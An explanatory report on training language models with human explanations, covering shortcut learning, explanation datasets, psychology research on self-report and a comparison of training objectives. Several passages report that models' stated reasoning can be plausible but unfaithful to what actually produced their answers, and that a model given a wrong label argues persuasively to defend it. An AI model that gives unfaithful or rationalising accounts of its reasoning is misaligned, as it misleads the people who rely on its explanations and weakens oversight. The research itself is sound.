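# Training language models on human explanations to match human reasoning

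## What it means for a model to reason like a human

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue or answer a user's text. To train one for a particular job, developers usually show it questions with the answers people chose, and they can also include people's reasons for those answers. Researchers have trained text-processing systems on human reasons since the 2000s, partly so that the systems would learn more from each example and partly in the hope that they would reach their answers in something like the way people do. It is hard to tell whether they do, because one can infer little from a correct answer about how a model reached it.

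Natural language inference, a standard task in the field, illustrates the problem. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) discusses a pair from SNLI, a large dataset for this task. The first sentence is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock," and the second is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Two models could both give the right answer, "contradiction", for different reasons. One could connect selling with taking money and find that the second sentence denies what the first implies, which is a reason most people would accept. The other could ignore the first sentence and respond to the word "not".

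The second model's score would overstate its ability to do the task. Paid workers wrote the second sentences in SNLI to fit given labels, and a quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so words like "nobody" and "never" became strong signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity. Such a word is called a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task.

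*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates shortcut learning with a toy case. A network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules then give correct answers: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People would go by shape. The network goes by position, and nothing in its training pictures marks that as the wrong choice. An ordinary test doesn't expose the problem either, because testers usually draw their examples from the same pool as the training data, where the pattern still holds. Telling the rules apart takes an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data. For example, a picture of a cow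 on a beach can expose a model that has learned to identify cows by the grass around them.

### Training on labels and training on explanations

Vassar College's *Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model as one that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. The model learns to do this by guessing the next word. Its guesses depend on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on a huge and varied body of text. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as pairs of sentences with their correct answers.

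Both stages commonly use the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text it should have produced. For a single word it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word:

loss = −log p(correct word | everything before it)

If the right answer is "contradiction" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 (using natural logarithms). If the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. For a longer text, the loss is the sum of the losses for each word. Training makes small changes to the parameters to lower this total.

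A training example's label is the answer attached to it. In label-only training, the model learns to produce the label without being given any reasons for it. Suppose both models in the bamboo stick example give "contradiction" a probability of 0.9. Both then have a loss of 0.11, so training on this example doesn't favor the model that understood the sentences.

Explanation training adds people's reasons to a model's training through the text, the loss or the reward. An explanation here is any record of reasons for a label; many papers call it a "rationale". Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, give an example from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations that people wrote. The first sentence describes a blond child kneeling on a couch, the second describes the child as having brown hair, and the label is "contradiction". The explanation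 reads: "The child would not have brown hair if he/she was blond." A highlight is an explanation made up only of the input words that a person marked as decisive, here perhaps "blond" and "brown".

In one simple form of explanation training, the model has to produce the label and then the written explanation, and its loss covers both:

loss = −log p(label | input) − log p(explanation | input, label)

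A model that ignores the first sentence now has a higher loss, because it has no good way to predict the word "blond". This makes the method attractive, but the model can still choose the label by shortcut. It can lower the second term by using the first sentence only to generate the explanation, since the formula doesn't require the label and the explanation to come from the same reasoning.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it a text to copy. The model writes an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The best-known recent example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how DeepSeek-AI trained a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs and a program checked the final answers. Training then subtracted the group's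 average reward from each output's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, and a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one 0, each right output ends up with about 1.7 and each wrong one with about −0.6. DeepSeek also gave a reward for placing the reasoning between the proper markers, but neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right is called an outcome reward. Like label-only training, it doesn't distinguish a good argument from one that reaches the right answer by luck. A developer can instead reward agreement with reasons that people gave, which is again explanation training.

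A model's reasoning trace is the text it writes before or while it reaches an answer. Traces often read like a person's scratch work, full of "wait" and "hmm". They can also serve as training material, in which case their source matters. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2025), which argues against reading human thought into traces, distinguishes traces written by people, recorded by search algorithms as they run, and generated by other language models. Only the traces people write are direct evidence of human reasons, and they are more expensive than the other two kinds. A model trained on another model's traces may learn a human style secondhand, along with whatever the first model got wrong about it.

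### Decisions, reasons and process

"Reasoning like a human" has at least three meanings, and papers in this area do not always specify which one. A model may make the same decisions as people, mistakes included. It may give the same reasons. Or it may reach its answers by a similar process.

When comparing decisions, mistakes matter because correct answers reveal little about how a solver reasons. Two solvers who are always right agree perfectly, however differently they work. If two solvers get the same questions wrong in the same way, their agreement is some evidence that they reason alike, but not proof.

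A pupil adds two-digit numbers in columns, from the right, and always forgets to carry. She writes 75 for 47 + 38. When asked why, she says that 7 and 8 make 15, so she wrote down the 5, and that 4 and 3 make 7. Three models are trained to resemble her.

| | Answer to 47 + 38 | Reason given | What produces the answer | Matches the pupil in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil | 75 | "7 and 8 make 15, put down 5; 4 and 3 make 7" | Adds columns from the right, drops the carry | |
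| Model A | 75 | "The sum is 85; take away 10" | Finds the true sum, subtracts 10 if the units reach ten | Decisions only |
| Model B | 85 | "7 and 8 make 15, put down 5; 4 and 3 make 7" | Looks the sum up in a stored list; writes the reason separately | Reasons only |
| Model C | 76 | "50 and 40 make 90, less a bit" | Adds columns from the right, drops the carry, but has several digit sums wrong (7 + 8 = 16) | Process only |

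Model A will agree with the pupil on every sum of this kind, so a teacher could use it to predict her marks, but not to find out what she has misunderstood. Model B gives her explanation word for word, but that explanation doesn't lead to the model's answer. Model C uses her method, but it gets a few number facts wrong, which changes its answers, and the explanation it prints describes a different method.

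The example is simplified in that its last two columns assume someone can observe the reasoning process. Researchers can read decisions and stated reasons, but in both people and models they have to infer the process, for instance from what a person says aloud while working or from where a solver spends its effort. A difference in answers is also weaker evidence of a difference in process than it seems. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) separates competence, what a system can compute under ideal conditions, from performance, how well it does on a given test. A student who knows the material can still freeze in an exam, and a model can fail because the test demanded something irrelevant or because it had too little room to write out intermediate steps.

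### Plausibility and faithfulness

The literature has terms for describing Model B's problem. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. To measure plausibility, researchers often compare the model's explanation with one that people gave. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark built on highlights, scores the overlap between the words a model picks out and the words people marked. In this report, plausibility therefore means how well a model's explanation agrees with the one people give, and faithfulness means how well it reflects what caused the model's answer. Some papers call faithfulness "fidelity".

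An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. If the model that responds to "not" printed "contradiction, because the second sentence contains *not*", its explanation would be faithful, but few people would accept it. The opposite failure, a plausible explanation that isn't faithful, is more worrying for anyone who trains on explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that learns from human-written justifications, then writes one for each decision. This training rewards sounding like a person, but it doesn't guarantee that the text has anything to do with how the system decided.

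Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that does not describe how the model reached that prediction. They call this possibly the worst case, since the judge will act on the explanation as if it were true. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, from the same year (2020), treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue for much the same reason. It defines plausibility as the power to convince, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful.

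People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation. Explanations that help people work better aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although every explanation was false. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to intervene on the model or its input, for example by deleting the words that supposedly mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be completely faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

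Plausibility measures how closely the reasons in an explanation resemble the reasons people give. Faithfulness concerns only the model, so an explanation can be faithful to a process that no human has ever used. An explanation that is both plausible and faithful does reveal something about process, because the model actually relied on what people say they rely on. It still doesn't show that the model's process is human, because people's accounts of their own reasoning are not always faithful. Kambhampati and colleagues recall the old finding from psychology that explanations given after the fact serve to teach or convince a listener, and may reveal little about the thinking that preceded them.

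### Whether the resemblance is worth having

The most practical reason to want a model to reason like a human is to keep it from relying on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues point out that larger datasets do not remove shortcuts, and removing the examples behind them can create new ones. Gururangan and colleagues warn that if someone deletes every contradiction in SNLI that contains "no", the word remains mostly in the other two classes and becomes a clue to those. An explanation instead indicates which parts of the input should matter. Hartmann and Sonntag list the hoped-for gains: less reliance on accidental patterns, better results on unfamiliar data, and the same quality from fewer labelled examples.

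People also want reasons they can check. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes visible reasoning as helpful to safety researchers. People also want to predict what a model will do next, as they can make a fair guess about a colleague's next decision on an application if they know why the colleague turned down the last one. Checking mainly requires the stated reasons to be faithful, whereas prediction requires decisions that stay human-like in untested cases, which is a lot to expect from a model that has only learned to phrase its reasons well.

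One objection to training models to reason like humans is that it limits their performance. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that a model which copies human reasoning can do no better than its human examples, and so never explores better routes that people do not take. This objection is part of a much older debate. Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay on the history of AI research, argues that building in "how we think we think" fails in the long run. It cites computer vision, where researchers discarded their hand-designed features once networks learned better ones. The essay's argument applies most directly to rules that researchers write into a system, and less to explanations used as training data, because a model can learn more or less from them than their authors put in.

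Millière and Rathkopf object to the standard itself. They use the term mechanistic chauvinism for the assumption that a model which solves a problem differently from people has not really solved it. Their example is also addition. A model that had memorised a giant table of sums would not be competent, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. A model with a general method would be competent even if no human adds that way. On this view, the problem with a shortcut is that it fails in new cases, not that it differs from human thought. That seems right, and it considerably narrows the case for a human-like process. It leaves open whether human reasons are a good way to teach a model the general method.

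Kambhampati and colleagues go further and consider the resemblance dangerous. A trace that reads like human thought can lead users to trust the answer whether or not it is correct, so the researchers want users to check the answer rather than look to the trace for reassurance.

By the summer of 2026 this had become an open dispute, which Quanta Magazine's July essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* presents through interviews. Nobody in it denies that the models work. That May, an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that "the whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could look at its chain of thought. But OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another model. Subbarao Kambhampati, lead author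 of *Position*, suspects that the models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, and compares their traces to words a person mumbles to jog the memory. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives a model any incentive to write faithful traces.

Bubeck also argues that discussing what the models can do is more productive than discussing why they can do it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute partly agrees. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, rests on statistical associations that nobody understands, and biologists use it because it seems to work. Still, she wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust the models outside fields such as mathematics and coding, where a proof or a program can be checked. The judge with the reoffending score has only the prediction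 and the explanation, and would not learn until years later, if at all, whether the prediction was right.

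## Collecting human explanations

The format in which people explain their answers limits what a model can learn from them. For example, a person might be asked, "A baker buys 3 boxes of 8 eggs for $12. On the way home, 5 eggs break. Can she make a cake that needs 20 eggs?" The label is "no", and the same person could explain it in four ways.

| Format | What the person gives |
|---|---|
| Highlight | "3 boxes of 8 eggs", "5 eggs break", "20 eggs" |
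| Free text, written after the answer | "She only has 19 whole eggs left, which is one too few." |
| Step-by-step solution | 3 × 8 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19. 19 is less than 20, so no. |
| Think-aloud record | "Twelve dollars, okay. Three eights, twenty-four, so yeah, she can... oh, five broke. Nineteen. No, then." |

Highlights probably take the least effort to collect of the four. Hartmann and Sonntag cite an early study in which labelling documents and marking the decisive words took people twice as long as labelling alone. The highlight above shows that the price is irrelevant and the broken eggs matter. It doesn't show that the answer requires multiplication, because a highlight can only show which parts of the input are important.

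Free-text explanations can include outside knowledge and causes. Hartmann and Sonntag suspect that writing them takes longer than highlighting, but they found no study that timed both. The sentence about the 19 eggs gives the deciding fact but leaves out the person's reasoning.

A step-by-step solution shows how to reach the answer, so a second person can check each line. The writer must be able to solve the problem and have the patience to write down every step, which for hard problems means paying an expert. The solution also omits whatever the writer cleaned up, such as an answer that seemed right at first.

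A think-aloud record is a transcript of what someone said while solving a problem, and it preserves false starts and the order of steps. Someone has to record the speech, transcribe it and interpret it, which used to make this format very expensive. It also misses whatever the person doesn't voice, such as how they know that three eights make 24.

### The first large datasets

*Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) calls e-SNLI (2018), which adds human explanations to SNLI, the first significant step towards explainable natural language inference. Crowd workers highlighted the words they considered crucial and wrote one explanation for each training pair and three for each evaluation pair. The dataset has about 570,000 pairs, enough to train neural networks. But people word the same reason so differently that automatic scoring is unreliable, so researchers usually compare 50 to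 100 of the human explanations with the model's by hand.

A year later, *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, a dataset of human explanations for the answers to a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw a question, the answer choices and the correct answer. They highlighted words in the question and wrote a short reason for the answer. For a question about what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, the answer was "have fun," and a worker wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

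The first version of CoS-E covers 7,610 training questions and 950 development questions, each explained by one worker. The software stopped workers who highlighted nothing, wrote fewer than four words or just copied the question or an answer. The researchers also replaced formulaic explanations, such as those saying that the answer is the only obvious option, with newly collected ones. Many explanations remained noisy. On some of the harder questions, workers only ruled out the wrong choices.

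Workers on both datasets justified a label that someone else had supplied, so every explanation is at least meant to support the correct answer, but the answer can also leak into the text. Rajani and colleagues measured this leakage with a classifier built on BERT, an early language model. It got 63.8% of the development questions right without explanations and 89.8% when it could read the human explanations in both training and testing. It still got 84.5% when it saw the explanation and the choices but not the question. Highlights, shown together with the question, raised accuracy only to 70.0%. The researchers call this comparison unfair, since the explainers knew the answer, and 58% of the explanations contain it outright.

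### Whether people know their own reasons

Detecting a leak is easier than telling whether an explanation describes what led the person to the answer. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that when people are asked what caused their judgments, they mostly work out a plausible cause and report that instead of looking inward.

In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. The researchers also discuss a 1931 experiment by Maier, whose participants had to tie together two cords hanging too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Participants then typically took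 less than 45 seconds to tie a weight to a cord and use it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that this hint had helped.

The strongest evidence against these self-reports comes from observers who only read descriptions of such experiments. They guessed much the same causes as the participants reported, including the wrong ones. If participants had privileged knowledge of their own reasoning, their reports should have been more accurate than the observers' guesses.

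Nisbett and Wilson thought that people's reports should be accurate when the real cause is also an obvious one. They admit that they chose situations where they expected errors, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Their studies also don't show whether people could report more accurately if someone interrupted them mid-thought.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, based their reply on that gap. In their model, people can report what is in short-term memory, which is whatever they are attending to at that moment. Saying it aloud changes little, even if they first have to put an image into words. But when people are asked for a reason they never attended to, they have nothing to remember and must infer an answer. On this view, the shoppers could not have reported the effect of position, because they had never noticed it.

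Ericsson and Simon also criticize how researchers questioned people in the earlier studies. In many studies, researchers asked only after the relevant thoughts had left short-term memory. In some, they asked things that people could answer without remembering anything, and in others they asked why a participant had behaved differently from a group the participant had never seen. Reports given during a task look much more reliable. In one card-sorting experiment, people stated their rule on each trial, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. In another experiment, people solving block puzzles aloud sometimes reported a sudden insight, but their transcripts always contained the steps that led up to it.

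They concede that such records are incomplete, because practised steps become automatic and never reach short-term memory, and because people tend to fall silent when a problem gets hard. They quote an earlier psychologist's remark that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe intermediate results, which is roughly what Ericsson and Simon want to collect. Both papers give reasons to distrust after-the-fact answers to "why?"

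The annotators for e-SNLI and CoS-E explained labels they had not chosen, which put them in the position of Nisbett and Wilson's observers. A model trained on their explanations can learn which reasons people accept for an answer. This may well be useful, but the explanations are not direct evidence of how anyone decides. Highlights have the same weakness, because marking the decisive words is another way of answering "why?". Step-by-step solutions depend less on the writer's self-knowledge. If the steps are valid, a model can learn from them how to reach the answer, even if the writer found it differently.

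Think-aloud records are the best of the four materials for training a model to follow the human process, but they are awkward to train on. In the egg transcript, 24 appears with no working, and a model trained on it would learn to say "yeah, she can" before correcting itself. A developer might cut that line if the goal is only correct answers, but would have to keep it to predict where people make mistakes.

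### Thinking aloud with 640 people

Classic think-aloud studies often had only a handful of participants, because a trained person had to interpret every transcript. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models to do most of the interpreting. Their participants played the Game of 24, in which players add, subtract, multiply or divide four numbers to make 24.

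The researchers recruited 700 people online and asked 640 of them to say everything that went through their minds. The other 60 were a control group and were not asked to do this. Each person had three minutes for each of ten problems. A voice detector checked every 20 seconds whether participants in the think-aloud group were talking, and prompted them to say more if they weren't. The session took a median of 34 minutes and paid $6.35, plus 10 cents per solved problem.

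A speech recognition model transcribed the recordings, and the researchers discarded those with nothing relevant. After all exclusions, 4,947 of the 6,400 attempts remained, from 541 people. The base pay for the think-aloud group comes to about 82 cents per usable record.

A language model then turned each transcript into a search graph, a map of the number combinations the person considered. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 9, and someone says, "Three times five is fifteen, plus nine is twenty-four, but I've still got the two." The graph runs from {2, 3, 5, 9} to {2, 9, 15} to {2, 24} and stops there. If the person continues with "I need four times six", the graph gets a backward link from 24 to {4, 6}, which marks a subgoal. This subgoal can be reached, since 9 − 5 is 4 and 2 × 3 is 6. A program checked the arithmetic in each graph and sent faulty ones back for correction up to five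 times.

Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand for comparison. All seven language models they tried agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, although the ranges overlapped considerably for the best models. The full set would have taken 816 hours at the human coders' pace, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they chose, coded it in under two hours for $74.

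Talking slowed people down a little, from 117.7 to 125.1 seconds on average. They solved 49% of the problems, while the control group solved 53% of the same problems, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The same problems were hard for both groups, so the researchers found no sign that talking changed how people reasoned. An earlier analysis that pooled 94 studies reached a similar conclusion.

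The records show patterns in people's reasoning that answers alone would not. People's searches clustered around particular sequences of two or three operations far more than random searches did. People considered division much less than the other operations. On the 29 problems that required division, only 20% of attempts succeeded, compared with 59% on the rest, and 47% of the people who failed never tried it. People also rarely worked backwards, with only 9% of attempts including a subgoal. Those who set exactly one subgoal succeeded more often than those who set none (65% against 53%), but this difference was weaker or absent when other language models coded the records.

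"Never tried division" means only that nobody heard the person try it. The graphs also can't represent a remark like "There has to be some multiplication here," which describes a hunch rather than a particular operation. The study shows that researchers can collect thousands of examples of spoken reasoning, at least for a task whose steps are easy to name. Sorting out what someone says while weighing a moral question or a job application would be much harder.

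### When explainers disagree

A dataset with one label and one explanation per item implies that there is one right way to read each item. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, tested this on 122 sentence pairs from MNLI, another inference dataset. They chose difficult pairs. On 110 of them, no more than three of the five original annotators had agreed. They hired 48 native English speakers to label the pairs, highlight the relevant words and explain their own choices. Annotators could choose more than one label. The resulting dataset, LiveNLI, contains 1,415 explanations, at least ten for each pair.

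In one pair of sentences, the speaker of the first is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second is "I'm so sick of summer." About two thirds of the weight went to "contradiction" and one third to "neutral". One person chose "contradiction" because the first sentence is about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. A third chose "neutral" because the same person could complain about both seasons. Jiang and colleagues found 16 cases, about 13% of the items, in which people gave the same label for clearly different reasons.

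People often answered different questions about the same item. One item included the claim that a commentator has a very large following among pundits because of his views on air strikes. Some annotators judged whether the following was large, and others judged whether his views explained it. Annotators split this way on 28 of the 122 items. Labels varied even on the 12 pairs where the original five annotators had been unanimous, and people gave legitimate reasons for the unexpected labels.

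The explanations also showed that six responses came from people who had misread the sentences, which their labels alone would not have revealed. The usual way of screening out careless workers, testing them on items with known answers, didn't work here.

In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in highlights, using two collections of social media posts. In the English collection, three people judged each of about 20,000 posts as normal, offensive or hate speech. In the Portuguese collection, two experts judged whether each of about 7,000 comments on Brazilian politicians was offensive. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on the English posts was 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights, and agreement on the Portuguese comments was 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for highlights.

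The usual way to merge annotators' highlights is to keep the words that most of them marked. In one English post about immigration, two annotators chose the label "hate speech" and a third chose "offensive". Only the third marked the word "idiot", so a majority vote discards both that person's label and the word that best explains it. Taking the union keeps every word that anyone marked. Averaging gives each word the share of annotators who marked it, so "idiot" gets 0.33 and "immigration", which all three marked, gets 1.

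Muscato and colleagues trained BERT-type classifiers on each version and conclude that the versions that keep disagreement generally do better, but their results are mixed. With one of their two training methods, they measured the distance between the model's label probabilities and the distribution of the annotators' labels, where 0 is a perfect match. Majority labels and majority highlights gave 0.180 on the English posts. Switching to union highlights alone reduced this to 0.124 but lowered accuracy on the majority label by about two points. Highlights made of randomly sampled words gave 0.131, so it isn't clear that the minority's reasons were responsible for the improvement. Union highlights brought no gain on the Portuguese comments. Averaging both labels and highlights helped in both languages, although that changes two things at once. All runs used a single random seed, so small differences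 may be chance.

### Letting a model write the explanations

Collecting ten human explanations per item is expensive. Jiang and colleagues tried having a version of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, write them instead. In a sample of 35 items, about 80% of its explanations supported the label they came with, but only about 60% also described the sentences plausibly. The explanations also varied less than the human ones. For the item about the commentator's following, they covered only whether the following was large.

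*A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether newer models could estimate the distribution of labels that 100 people had already given to each of 341 sentence pairs. Each pair also had four expert labels, each with a written explanation. The model saw either the pair alone, the pair with the experts' labels and explanations, or the pair with the same labels but explanations written by the model. Its estimate was the set of probabilities it gave to the three possible answers. The scores below are KL divergences, which measure how far the estimate is from the real distribution, so lower is better.

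| What the model saw | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pair only | 0.259 | 0.265 |
| With human labels and human explanations | 0.238 | 0.187 |
| With human labels and model explanations | 0.234 | 0.192 |
| With one model explanation per possible label, no human labels | 0.295 | 0.252 |

The model's explanations worked about as well as the experts', as long as people supplied the labels. The content of the explanations also mattered, since the estimates became clearly worse when the researchers swapped in explanations that argued for the same label but came from other sentence pairs. A third model, Mixtral, gained nothing useful from either kind of explanation.

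This is a good way to save money for anyone who only needs to know how opinion divides. It is weaker support for training a model on such texts as if they were human reasons, because the test measures the spread of labels, and a model could get that right while giving reasons that none of the 100 people had. Human explanations were also more varied than model-written ones. In a further check on 100 pairs, an annotator sorted the model's explanations into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The rejected explanations helped the estimates at least as much as the accepted ones, so an explanation can evidently help predict labels even if a person would not endorse it.

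### What a collector should record

Later users of a dataset can't recover most of these circumstances from the text, so whoever collects it has to write them down.

A record should first state whether the explainer was a crowd worker, an expert or a model, and whether they chose the label or received it. Models can also process human explanations later. The search graphs in the Game of 24 study describe human thoughts, but one model transcribed the speech and another interpreted it, so it is worth keeping the original recordings.

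The timing of an explanation matters because of the dispute over verbal reports. The record should include whether the person spoke during the task or wrote afterwards, how long afterwards, and whether they had already seen the correct answer.

The format includes the exact instructions given to annotators and any filters, since a model will imitate their effects. Hartmann and Sonntag note that e-SNLI's instructions encouraged workers to reuse their highlighted words in the free text. If highlights and free text train equally good models on e-SNLI, that may only be a result of this instruction.

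Disagreement between annotators is easily lost, because individual judgments can't be recovered from a majority vote. Storing each person's label and explanation together under an anonymous identifier preserves the disagreement, and researchers can still compute a majority, union or average later.

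## Choosing a training objective for written explanations

A developer with a dataset of questions, labels and written explanations has to decide which of these the model should learn to produce, and in what order. In the baker example, the input x is the question about the eggs, the label y is "no", and the explanation r is "She only has 19 whole eggs left, which is one too few." Developers can build at least five training objectives from these three texts. The choice of objective can change accuracy by more than ten points, and it determines what the model can do when someone uses it.

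### Five objectives for the same example

Label-only training is the baseline:

loss = −log p(y | x)

The model learns to answer "no" immediately. This option requires the least compute for training and inference, but it teaches the model nothing about justifying its answers.

Explanation-first training has the model write the explanation and then the label:

loss = −log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

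At test time, the model writes its own explanation before it answers. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) survey training on written reasoning in *Putting on the Thinking Hats*. They say this order is the most widely adopted because it lets a model break a hard problem into easier ones. It is also slow, and early mistakes lead to errors in later steps. For example, a model that writes "3 × 8 = 27" will then subtract 5, get 22 and answer "yes".

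A less obvious problem is that during training the model predicts the label after reading the person's explanation, which often gives the label away. In *e-SNLI* (2018), Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, without the two sentences, and it was right 96.83% of the time. With explanations like these, the second term of the loss soon becomes tiny, and nearly everything left to learn is in the explanation.

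Label-first training reverses the order, as in the formula from the start of this report:

loss = −log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y)

A developer can stop the model after the label and get an answer as quickly as from a model trained only on labels, or let it continue and get a reason too. The explanation can't change the label because it is written afterward, but training on explanations can affect the label by changing the model's parameters.

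A model that has learned the data perfectly has the same total loss whether the explanation r or the label y comes first, since p(r | x) × p(y | x, r) and p(y | x) × p(r | x, y) both equal the probability of the label and explanation together, given the question x. The order matters for real models, which are imperfect, because only label-first training trains them to predict the label directly from the question.

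The remaining two objectives split each example into two tasks. The developer puts an instruction before the question to request either the label or the reasoning, and uses the same instructions at test time to choose between a quick answer and a reasoned one. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that training is often more stable this way than with label-first training. However, the model produces the label and the reasoning in separate texts, which can contradict each other.

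*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of this split, called Mix and Align. In both, the reasoning examples end with the label, so the model learns to answer either directly or after an explanation. The versions differ mainly in how they average the loss.

### How a long explanation crowds out the label

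Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the label is 1 token long and the explanation is 60. The usual way to compute the loss is to average over all the tokens in a batch, the group of examples that the model processes before each update. Mix does this:

loss = (label loss + sum of the 60 explanation losses) / 61

The label gets 1/61 of the weight, or about 1.6%. Align takes two separate averages and adds them:

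loss = label loss + (sum of the 60 explanation losses) / 60

Now the label gets half the weight.

The difference is large in practice. Suppose the model gives the right label a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30, and has a loss of 0.5 on each of 60 explanation tokens. The pooled average is (2.30 + 30) / 61, or 0.53. Raising the right label's probability to 0.9 lowers the average only to 0.49. The average would fall just as far if the model still got the label wrong but reduced its loss on each explanation token from 0.5 to 0.46, perhaps by learning the explainer's favorite phrases. With separate averages added together, learning the label cuts the total loss from 2.80 to 0.61, while improving the explanation could cut it by at most 0.5.

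Explanation-first and label-first training have the same problem when the developer averages over the whole text, and a developer who changes nothing will usually get the pooled version. The remedy is old. In 2018 Camburu and colleagues had already noticed that the explanation loss dwarfed the label loss, and gave each a weight:

loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gave the best accuracy on held-out data.

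### Results from 34 Chinese datasets

Shi and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the five objectives. They gathered 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of language understanding task, such as judging whether a post supports a policy or whether two questions mean the same thing. Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo model generated the 252,507 explanations and was given the correct label each time. The researchers discarded explanations that ended in a different answer and had people rewrite those that mentioned the model had been given the label.

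Showing the label made the explanations much better, as long as the label was right. In one trial, the researchers deliberately told Hunyuan-turbo that "What's the meaning of lily?" and "What does lily mean?" do not match. It argued at length that different wording might signal a different intent in some contexts. A model trained on such explanations learns to defend a given answer, much as the e-SNLI workers did.

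Shi and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen1.5-Chat, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, each on one task at a time. They used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The scores below are averages over five tasks and three runs.

| Training | How the model answers | 0.5B | 1.8B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
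| None | Directly | 24.00 | 42.21 | 62.87 | 78.44 |
| Label-only | Directly | 73.39 | 80.55 | 88.51 | 91.38 |
| Label-first | Directly | 68.09 | 75.44 | 84.42 | 89.88 |
| Mix | Directly | 70.47 | 77.96 | 86.98 | 90.99 |
| Align | Directly | 77.03 | 83.49 | 88.81 | 91.78 |
| Explanation-first | After an explanation | 61.25 | 67.95 | 80.02 | 87.03 |
| Align | After an explanation | 65.50 | 72.40 | 81.81 | 88.08 |

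Three of the four ways of adding explanations produced worse models than label-only training at every size. The fourth, Align, beat label-only training by 3.6 points in the smallest model, but by only 0.3 at 7 billion parameters and 0.4 at 32 billion. The researchers report no spread between runs for these averages, so the gains in the larger models may be too small to matter.

The pattern across tasks fits the weighting explanation. Reading comprehension with common sense had the longest explanations, more than twice as long as those in plain reading comprehension. If long explanations outweigh the label during training, Mix should lower scores most on that task, and it did at all four model sizes. It lowered the 7B model's score by 6.6 points on that task and by less than 0.6 points on each of the others.

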